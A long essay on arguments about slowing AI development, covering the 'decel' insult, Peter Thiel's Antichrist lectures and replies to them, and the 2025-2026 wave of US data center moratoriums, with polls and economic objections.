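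The replies that worked against the Luddite Award do not work against "decel". Russell and Tegmark could list the great computer scientists who had worried about AI and conclude that "Luddite" had lost its meaning, but such a list proves nothing about "decel", because a great computer scientist may well want AI to go slower. Accelerationists aimed the word mainly at people in technology. Asparouhova wrote that if decels had a face, it would be that of Big Tech employees, who had settled for promotions when they could have been making history. Verdon's friends pictured decels as rich people cut off from ordinary life, nearly the opposite of the hungry framework knitters among the original Luddites.

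Musk has been grouped with both the decels and the accelerationists. He won the Luddite Award in January 2016 for warning about AI. In March 2023 Verdon praised him for wanting to "accelerate to the stars", and later that month he signed the pause letter. By November TechCrunch was using him as its example of a decel, and two years later an article about President Trump put him back among the accelerationists. For most of this time Musk was both warning about AI and paying people to build it, so the changing labels reflect what the speakers needed more than any change in him.

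In one respect "decel" is a more accurate insult than "Luddite". It names something the target may want, and leads fairly directly to the question of whether slowing down would do more good than harm. But it implies that technology has a single speed, a view the founders did not hold consistently. Bayeslord insisted that he favored work on alignment, meaning research on making AI do what people intend, and that he only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Yet alignment researchers often want more time, and people who ask for it are called decels.

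Labels like "decel" also benefit the people who use them. Santiago Cortés quotes the design professor Ruby Justice Thelot, who said that "e/acc" in a Twitter profile let technologists tell each other they were doing something good and that "we have a common enemy". The movement's 2023 coming-out party was called "Keep AI Open", and DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes members who had bonded over late-night conversations and their shared scorn for "decels" and "doomers".

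### The "decel president"

In 2025 the journalist Emanuel Maiberg used the word against the accelerationists themselves in a 404 Media article, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Andreessen, Musk and other technology investors had supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election, partly because they hoped for lighter rules on AI. According to the article's subheading, the accelerationists "methodically blew off each of their toes" with a sniper rifle.

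Maiberg's case rests on a brain drain that Trump had set off and tariffs that hurt technology companies, according to Techmeme's summary, *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*. AI laboratories depend on scientists, many of them from abroad, and Trump's administration cut research grants and made it harder for foreign students and skilled workers to come. They also depend on imported equipment, which tariffs make more expensive. But the administration exempted computers and chips from some of its largest tariffs in April 2025, which weakens the argument about tariffs.

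Trump handled AI regulation as his backers had asked. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described accelerationists as controlling Washington's AI policy in late 2025. Trump had scrapped his predecessor's modest federal rules and was considering an order to punish states that passed their own. Tech Policy Press had also described his second term as driven by accelerationism. A year later, Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quoted the Washington Post as saying that his administration had rolled back regulations and embraced AI's rapid expansion.

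Whether Trump was a decel in 2025 depends on the definition. He did not believe that technology was moving too fast, so he does not meet Cambridge's definition. Smith's definition counts effects and includes people who would never accept the name. Under it, Maiberg has a good case about science in general but a much weaker one about AI, where investment kept growing. Smith had also named hostility to vaccines and solar power as the clearest examples of decel thinking, and Trump's administration was unfriendly to both.

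The charge became easier to make in 2026, as some officials grew more worried about the most powerful models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the accelerationists were losing influence, and that David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar for a seat on a science advisory council. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* went further than Maiberg, saying in its headline that Trump "is shutting down AI". Techdirt argued that the investors had cared about access all along. When Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump on a podcast, they spent much of the time complaining that President Biden would not meet them.

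## Peter Thiel's 2025 lectures and the Luddite as Antichrist

Andreessen had called letting people die for lack of AI a form of murder. In September 2025 Peter Thiel, another Silicon Valley investor, went further. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, told a private audience in San Francisco that the Antichrist of today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the deceiver who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel based the remark on a political argument, parts of which are better than the insult. He argued that fear of technology leads to world government, which in turn leads to tyranny.

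### Four lectures off the record

Acts 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, organized Thiel's four lectures at the Commonwealth Club. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reported in advance that they would be off the record. According to *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026), the organizers forbade mobile phones, and an attendee who published notes on the first lecture lost his invitation to the rest.

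Journalists obtained recordings anyway. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) appeared on 10 October, four days after the last lecture, and the Guardian and the libertarian magazine Reason also obtained recordings. The public has seen only the extracts that journalists chose from about eight hours of talk. But the outlets agree on the wording of the main passages, and when Thiel's spokesman commented on one passage, he explained it and did not deny it.

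Thiel may not have minded the leak. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him telling the audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick".

### Whom Thiel named

In the first lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove, a scientist doing evil science, in the 17th or 18th century, but today would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* reproduces the quotation from the Post. Thiel was referring to Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone.

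In the second lecture Thiel added the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes "legionnaire", a word for a foot soldier, to mean someone who helps the Antichrist without knowing it. Other things Thiel said support this reading. Thiel expected the Antichrist to be a "youthful conqueror" who takes over the world at about 33, the age at which Christ and Alexander the Great died. Yudkowsky, at 46, was too old to fit this description. Thiel was saying that the Antichrist would hold opinions like Yudkowsky's, and that people like Yudkowsky would help the Antichrist gain power.

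Thiel discussed other candidates less seriously. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to him, reports that he considered Bill Gates but rejected the idea. He also said he would listen to anyone who sincerely argued that Donald Trump was the Antichrist. His spokesman told the Post that Thiel did not believe this and knew that Trump's critics wouldn't make the case. Arc mistakenly lists Marc Andreessen as a candidate. Thiel had ruled him out, joking that the Antichrist would be popular.

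Thiel's Antichrist can also be a system or a country. He described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". He called the United States a natural candidate both for Antichrist and for *katechon*, Paul's Greek word in the New Testament for whatever holds the Antichrist back. A category that can include a climate campaigner, the banking system and the United States is too broad to be very informative about Yudkowsky.

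### From fear to world government

Thiel had made the argument before. *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a WIRED article reposted by Reader Supported News, describes an earlier talk on the same theme. He explained the argument most clearly in an October 2024 interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford.

He began with a hole in the plot of two old novels about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the villain takes over the world by giving hypnotic speeches, and neither author explains why everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. His argument has five steps:

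1. People learn that technology could destroy the world, whether through nuclear war, engineered disease or AI.
2. Frightened people will accept almost anything that promises safety.
3. Because the danger could come from any country, someone has to control every country, and that requires a world government.
4. A world government would have no rivals, and nobody could move away from it, so it would become a tyranny.
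5. The Antichrist can therefore take power by talking about Armageddon all the time.

Thiel also fears stagnation. He thinks progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, partly because people had reasonable worries about where it was leading. In the Hoover interview he said that a "fully Luddite program" of zero growth would make politics nastier and more totalitarian, because people would be fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. He granted that new technologies were dangerous but thought it more dangerous not to develop them.

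In November 2025 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a literary version of the argument, "Voyages to the End of the World", in *First Things*. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb had presented a choice between one world and none. Thiel and Wolfe rephrase the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say that a Christian should answer "Neither". Thiel had told Robinson that the purpose was to make both options sound terrible so that people would look for a third, because one world sounds attractive if the only alternative is no world at all.

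Thiel's theological claims are that an Antichrist is coming, that he will arrive before Armageddon, and that his slogan will be "peace and safety". Nobody can test the first two. For the third, Thiel cites 1 Thessalonians 5:3, but that verse attributes the words to people in general, who are saying them when sudden destruction comes. It reads most naturally as a warning against complacency, and Yudkowsky is not complacent about AI.

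The other steps are claims about politics, and Thiel could defend them without the Bible. In the third lecture he said there were rational objections to a world state, such as high taxes, but that without the biblical context "you will never find it scary enough". So he was using fear of the end of the world to win support for a political position, which is how he expected the Antichrist to operate. He may still be right about world government, but if he can have good intentions in talking about the apocalypse for eight hours, Yudkowsky can have good intentions in talking about it too.

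### What nuclear fear led to

There is good evidence that frightened people give governments more power. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and parts of the surveillance it allowed lasted for decades. *Reason* compares Thiel's argument with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each national crisis and never shrank all the way back.

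These were national governments, though. In eighty years, fear of atomic war has so far not led to a world government. Thiel and Wolfe quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreeing that without world government there would be no permanent peace, and without peace there would be atomic war. There has been no atomic war since, even without a world government.

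They also cite a speech of June 1963 in which President Kennedy called for "peace for all time", and say he revived the one-world idea. In the same speech, Kennedy announced talks in Moscow about nuclear testing. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Later agreements slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and helped reduce the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Fear of the bomb led mostly to limited agreements between governments that still distrusted each other.

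Thiel could reply that these bargains left the danger in place. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, and the world has had some lucky escapes. Anyone who insists on removing the danger completely may end up wanting a world government, as Oppenheimer did, but most people who fear nuclear war have settled for less than complete safety.

I find the fourth step plausible. Rival countries give people somewhere to flee to and something to compare their own government with, and a world state would remove both. The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of this case in 2008, in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Thiel told Robinson that people should worry far more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it", but Bostrom had already helped to publish a warning about a world state. Even if everyone had neglected that danger, it would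 not follow that it was larger than the others.

The evidence on stagnation is mixed. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power, and some economists have found that societies are more tolerant when incomes are rising. But Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and is still a peaceful democracy. Limiting the most powerful AI systems is also very different from ending growth, since economies grew for two centuries without them.

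Thiel's own estimate of AI makes this part of the argument harder to defend. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet had in the late 1990s. If he is right, delaying the most advanced systems would be unfortunate but would hardly lead to tyranny. If AI is instead so powerful that civilization will stagnate without it, the people who fear it deserve a more careful answer.

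### Yudkowsky and "all science"

The charge of wanting to stop all science is the most extreme form of the claim that Luddites oppose technology itself, and it fits Yudkowsky badly. When he started his institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, he hoped to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He changed his mind over the next few years because he came to think that such a system would not be safe unless someone worked out how to make it safe.

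Thiel paid for some of that work. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a book on OpenAI which says that Thiel began funding the institute in 2005. The next year he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that became a meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. Thiel was funding research into building AI safely, and Yudkowsky was not yet asking governments to forbid it. This history therefore doesn't make Thiel a hypocrite, but he can't have mistaken Yudkowsky for someone who hates science.

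By 2025 Yudkowsky did want a ban on one line of research, the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because he thinks it would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the week of Thiel's first lecture. In an Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, he called for an "international treaty" to stop the race to superintelligence. He favors using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, and in a 2023 essay he had suggested exempting AI trained only on problems in biology.

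The halt he wants is still large. He and Soares want to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which is clearly science. It would have been fair to say that he wants to stop some computer science, by force if necessary.

The other two examples fit no better. Thunberg told members of Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists, and in 2022 she said that Germany would be wrong to close working nuclear plants if it burned coal instead. Bostrom has at least written that "effective global governance" may be necessary, a phrase Robinson read out in the Hoover interview. But he has long been enthusiastic about technology that would extend human life and intelligence, and in a 2003 paper he tried to calculate how much value humanity loses by developing slowly.

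### Enforcing a limit on AI

In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends the lectures as an exercise in thinking. He writes that people need some model before they can reason about a new problem, even if the model is wrong in various ways. He treats the Antichrist as a model of how "a one-world state of total 'safety'" might come about, which doesn't require expecting a beast with ten horns to rise from the sea. He is most unsettled by the idea that a protector can become the thing it was protecting people from. A government that saved the world from AI might keep the powers it used to do so.

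Lonsdale also asks readers to trust Thiel because he invested early in Facebook and backed Trump before others did. Those decisions don't qualify Thiel to predict the end of the world, but Lonsdale's main point doesn't depend on them. People who want a worldwide limit on AI do need to explain who would enforce it and what would stop the enforcers from abusing their power.

Thiel told Robinson that stopping everyone from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". This is an exaggeration for the largest systems. Companies train them on many thousands of specialized chips that only a few firms can make, in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and visit the data centers without monitoring what people type.

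Over time, though, Thiel's fear becomes more realistic. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit that covers only giant data centers today would have to cover smaller ones later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They suggest that an international authority should have to monitor anyone with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024, even someone with nine in a garage. A permanent ban on those terms would require far more surveillance than a pause of a year or two, and the surveillance could keep growing.

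A treaty also needs to be backed by force. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules. There is some precedent for this, since countries already threaten each other over nuclear programs, but it is dangerous, as he acknowledges.

Arms control suggests that rivals can check each other's compliance without a single authority over them, but only while both want the arrangement to last. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile plant for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. That treaty worked for a long time without giving anyone power over both countries, but it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew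 and accused Russia of cheating.

Thiel's argument leaves out the power that AI could give to whoever controls it. A government with very capable AI could watch its citizens more closely than any treaty inspector could, and a company or country that got far enough ahead in AI might be able to dominate the rest. *Reason* notes that Douthat had suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's own surveillance technology. In the lectures, Thiel conceded that the government had "partially co-opted" PayPal and Palantir. Someone who fears world tyranny above all has reasons to worry about both a global ban on AI and a race to build it, and Thiel has spent far more time on the ban.

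Thiel also opposes national limits, and Lichtenberg notes that he has argued for 30 years that regulation is the main obstacle to technological progress. The National Catholic Reporter reported that he told the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026 that Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical on AI had called for regulation, was "working for the Chinese Communists". He meant that American officials might listen to the pope but Chinese officials would not, so only the United States would slow down. He was still making the point in September, according to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in closed lectures in Nashville the following month, he accused the pope and Barack Obama of exploiting AI's unpopularity and described regulation as a step toward a "one world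 government".

Together, these objections rule out almost any limit on AI. They imply that a limit adopted only by America would help China, and that one adopted by every country would help the Antichrist. An agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors from each, would avoid both objections, and Thiel's comments on trade could support one. He told Robinson that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, so long as people who don't believe in free trade negotiate them. By the same reasoning, people who distrust world government would be good negotiators for an AI treaty.

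### Replies from Yudkowsky, theologians and effective altruists

Yudkowsky answered in a statement to the Post, quoted in full in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*. He said that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation "compatible with conventional Christian belief". He answered the theology neatly but did not address the question about enforcement.

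Douglas Farrow, a Catholic theologian, has given the most thorough religious answer. His *Corrupting the Katechon* denies that "Antichrist or Armageddon" is a biblical choice. In scripture, he writes, Armageddon is "Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate", so the answer could only be "both". He doubts that technology investors are the right people to hold the Antichrist back, since so many of them are keen on surveillance and control of data. He also complains that Thiel and Wolfe show no interest in Jesus Christ.

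Others objected to what Thiel had substituted for the usual doctrine. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told RTÉ that the Antichrist is the power that stops the coming of God's kingdom, but that for Thiel it is whatever stops technological progress. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife pointed out that Paul never says what the restraining force is, which leaves Thiel free to supply his own answer.

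The argument became more public when Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. Bove (2026) described his theory as a political flashpoint in Italy, and the Catholic universities initially linked to the event denied any official part in it. Thiel later wrote that a priest who had not attended had publicly wondered whether to burn Thiel as a heretic, according to an extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026).

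Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose companies would gain from weaker rules. His other objection, which seems to me more serious, is that if the people who want rules for AI are soldiers of the Antichrist, even unwitting ones, nobody can discuss with them whether a particular rule is any good. The older insult, "Luddite", made its target look foolish, but people sometimes compromise with those they consider foolish.

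Thiel had told Robinson that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist and "an effective altruist". Some effective altruists responded by restating his argument in secular terms. In their version, would-be tyrants often exaggerate a threat to gain power, so people should be suspicious when someone demands sacrifices to prevent a danger that may not be large. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. The Bible doesn't help answer that question, and Thiel has offered little evidence on it.

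Some people who worry about AI share Thiel's fear of concentrated power. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, criticized many AI safety proposals for relying too heavily on central control, without calling anyone a Luddite. She wrote that people who wanted both safety and an open, changing society needed better proposals.

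## The data center moratorium that was dismissed as a Luddite idea

Thiel expected limits on AI to come from a world government, but U.S. counties and cities, which decide what companies may build, had already begun to set some. On 16 December 2025 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for a national halt to data center construction. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Within a year a conservative Republican senator and several leading House Democrats had called for one too, though not always for his reasons.

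### What his critics called it

Sanders said in an online video that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". He talked about jobs, children's development and who would benefit from AI, but did not mention the climate. Environmental groups had made the demand before him. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 of them, led by Food & Water Watch, wrote to congressional leaders that December to ask for a federal moratorium.

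Sanders's critics were rude about the moratorium, but few of them used the word "Luddite". Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025) attributed the idea to the anxiety that socialists feel "whenever capitalism is working". In *The Bernie Sanders plan to sabotage the future*, the columnist Rich Lowry called it possibly "the most poisonously stupid idea of the year" and wrote of Sanders's "troglodyte opposition" to a productivity revolution. In the first round of replies, the Washington Examiner's editorial *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* came closest to the label, describing his warning about jobs as "an argument as old as the Luddites smashing looms".

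Early in 2026, the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's proposed moratorium his "worst idea yet" and wrote that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good", as quoted in Gallatin's *The Data Center Conundrum* (2026). Sanders answered that Jeff Bezos owned the Post and that Bezos's company, Amazon, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. "What a surprise," he said, according to Common Dreams. The editorial had already disclosed the connection, and pointing it out again did not rebut the board's argument that AI could help workers.

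### Denver and "not anymore"

On 23 February 2026, the mayor of Denver announced a moratorium on data centers in the city. Sen. Bernie Sanders responded the same day in a statement from his office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He said that people had seen the proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea" when he made it, but no longer did.

He did not say who had seen it that way. "Fringe" was accurate, since no other member of Congress had proposed a moratorium. "Luddite" seems to have been partly his own summary of the hostile reception, in which critics only occasionally used the word.

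Denver's decision to pause data center construction also supported Sanders less than he suggested. He said local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, but he added that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and could escape human control. A mayor can worry about the city's water supply without holding a view on either risk, so the decision was evidence that pausing construction had become respectable, but not that slowing AI had.

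### What the bill would halt

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill on 25 March. The text from Sanders's office, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center as soon as it became law.

The bill's definition of a data center has two parts, although news reports usually gave the threshold as 20 megawatts. A site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Any other site counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the kind of equipment AI needs, meaning liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. A large air-cooled building with ordinary servers that use less power could still go ahead.

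The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that expressly ended it and that ensured all of the following:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New AI data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
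- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- The projects receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

Some of these conditions are ordinary regulations, and others may be impossible to satisfy. No government has found a way to adopt a major technology without displacing any workers, so the second condition, read strictly, would make the halt permanent. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are more like political demands than binding legal limits. Still, the moratorium was a far larger request than the six-month pause on training that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

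The bill's findings quote that institute's letter and Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", one of the warnings for which ITIF's voters gave him a Luddite Award. Two other quotations, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, match the bill poorly. Both had said they would support slowing down if other countries did too, but Sanders's moratorium would start regardless of what other countries did.

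To deal with foreign competition, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover Britain and Japan as well as China. It would hurt countries that depend on American chips more than it would hurt China, which makes some of its own.

The bill had little chance of passing. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China.

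### From county boards to governors

Local governments were moving much faster than Congress. Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans since August 2025, according to Noor. Prince George's County in Maryland stopped issuing permits that September, after more than 20,000 people signed a petition. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had moratoriums and 12 states were considering them by the time of the bill.

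Maine's legislature voted for a temporary statewide ban in April, but New York's was the first to take effect. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June (Lind, 2026), and in July Governor Kathy Hochul imposed one on new large data centers by executive order. At the start of August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had spent years attracting data centers, paused permits for them until regulators had examined their effects on the grid, the water supply and nearby communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*).

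The opponents came from both parties and differed in their general attitude to technology. In Michigan, a Republican state representative led a bipartisan moratorium effort, and the Missouri Farm Bureau wanted rural people to decide about building on farmland. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* quotes James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, complaining that nobody was building a data center "next door to Mar-a-Lago". In Ohio, the Democratic candidate for governor, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium". OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that her Republican opponent, the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted data center companies to pay their neighbors' power bills.

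### Who said "Luddites" that summer

The insults became more common as the moratoriums spread. In July the columnist David Harsanyi wrote in *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026) that the most effective opponents were "the same Luddites" who had used environmental fears to stop earlier projects. He was describing professional campaigners, though by then the opponents could easily include Republican farmers. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* had already called the movement a "moral panic" and compared it to the Clamshell Alliance, which fought a nuclear power station in New Hampshire in the 1970s.

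On 24 August the conservative site Townhall reported a warning from Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana. According to Bolt (2026), in *‘First They Killed Our Timber Mills’*, Sheehy attacked a bipartisan "war on AI data centers" that threatened American jobs and technological leadership. The phrase "long live the Luddites" appears in the article's web address, so it seems to be Townhall's joke and not Sheehy's accusation. Sheehy's own comparison concerned people who lose their work when others block an industry. Assessing that claim about consequences requires an estimate of how many jobs a data center provides once construction ends.

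Many people in Montana, Sheehy's state, disagreed. Nearly 50,000 signed a petition against a data center planned beside the Blackfoot River, and the landowner withdrew, according to a guest column in the Flathead Beacon. The columnist denied that opponents simply didn't want anything built nearby, and wrote that Montanans remembered industries "taking the wealth and leaving communities with the scars".

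A week after Sheehy's warning, President Trump wrote that the only reason for a community to refuse data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) reported. He was making the same accusation without using the word "Luddite". It is plainly false as a statement about everyone's reasons, because residents had been citing other concerns for months, including noise, pollution and their electricity bills.

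### Hawley's moratorium

Republicans suffered heavy losses in the November midterm elections. On 11 November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). He included it in a list of things for Senate Republicans to do in the following six weeks, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax.

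Hawley's spokesman said the halt should last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". That condition is much easier to satisfy than Sanders's, and is unrelated to AI escaping human control. Hawley had been working on electricity costs since February, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act. It would require data centers to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

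On 17 November a group of leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium. Their reasons included energy costs and the environment, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But support for halting construction had not extended to halting AI. When Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates in August about halting AI, several avoided the question (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill and declined to comment on stopping AI.

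Some of the support was also temporary. Abbott lost his election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, whose campaign had called his moratorium "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the vote. On 27 November, Hawking (2026) reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Texas had lifted it. Hinojosa had promised her own moratorium and was due to take office in January.

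### What the polls asked

Polls on data centers and polls on AI ask about different things, and the questions about data centers also vary.

| Date | Who answered, and about what | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US adults, on the growing use of AI in daily life | Half were more concerned than excited | Noor |
| Published January 2026 | Pennsylvania voters, on new data centers | 34% in support, 42% opposed | The Spectator Australia |
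| February 2026 | Voters, on which of two data center issues worried them more | Utility costs won 64% of the pairings, energy consumption 59% | Noor |
| Published by July 2026 | Americans, on building an AI data center in their area | About 70% opposed (48% strongly), 27% in favor | Harsanyi |
| October 2026 | US adults, on the speed of AI development | Most thought it too fast | AP-NORC |

Semafor attributes the seven-in-ten figure to Gallup. The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated*, an editorial that argued conservatives should resist the opposition, put it at 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. The jump from 42 percent in Pennsylvania to about 70 percent nationally may reflect a change of mind, but the national question was about people's own neighborhoods, and people who approve of prisons or airports often don't want one nearby.

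The AP-NORC result is closer to Sanders's concern. It suggests that most Americans share his sense that AI is moving too fast, which makes that view hard to call eccentric. It does not show that they want a ban on data center construction, since people who share his concern may prefer safety tests for new models or tighter rules for children. None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept a national halt if it slowed the economy.

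### The case against a moratorium

The moratorium also faces objections on its merits, and the most immediate is its economic cost. Reason noted that many analysts argued in 2025 that the investment boom was propping up an economy weakened by tariffs and high borrowing costs. Lowry cited an estimate that the world would spend $7 trillion on data centers by 2030, 40 percent of it from the United States. Stopping that suddenly could put many construction workers out of a job. According to Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, Sanders has since admitted that his ban could cause a recession and said technology companies should have foreseen it. If the boom is a bubble, some of that loss will come anyway, but a ban would bring it sooner and stop sound projects along with foolish ones.

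Another objection is that American restraint would help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason, in *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), that the bill should be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". The objection is strong against Sanders and Hawley, because a long national halt would probably lead companies to build elsewhere and reduce the United States' lead. It is weak against Denver, because a county that refuses one building has almost no effect on that lead when the company can go to the next county.

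Reason also argued that towns can already refuse data centers, so a national ban takes the choice away from places that want them. Loudoun County in Virginia, for instance, used data center taxes to help cut its residents' car tax. Local choice is a good answer to complaints about noise, which stays near the building, but electricity costs can spread across a utility's whole territory, including towns that never had a vote on the project. Local choice deals with the worries Sanders shares with Denver's mayor, but a county board can do nothing about the ones he added, that AI could threaten jobs everywhere or human control of the technology.

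Data centers also have many uses besides AI. An opinion article, The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), complained that the city had treated its "digital plumbing" as a public enemy, though hospital records, emergency dispatch and payrolls depend on it. Seattle had stopped applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (about the load of 16,000 homes), whatever their purpose. The objection applies less to Sanders's bill because it includes tests for AI equipment. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy* (2026) made a similar point about cloud computing and called a nationwide moratorium "a historic mistake".

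Some critics of the moratorium share its supporters' distrust of the companies. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stressed the need to hold the companies accountable. Holly Jean Buck, a former Energy Department official, called a national ban "a massive strategic blunder for the left" in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. According to Heatmap, her article also argued that environmentalists should not court conservative allies who did not seem to share their long-term goals. The difference between Hawley's condition and Sanders's list suggests that she was right about the alliance, because a guarantee from Congress on electricity rates would give Hawley what he asked for but meet hardly any of Sanders's demands.

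### Who pays for the power lines

Both sides have the most evidence about electricity. Wholesale prices near data centers have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, according to The Spectator Australia's *Inside the Democrats' AI skepticism* (2026). That is the increase in the worst places, measured from a period when the pandemic had depressed demand, and wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. Reason's writers reply that data center owners pay for new generating capacity, which often lowers prices for everyone else.

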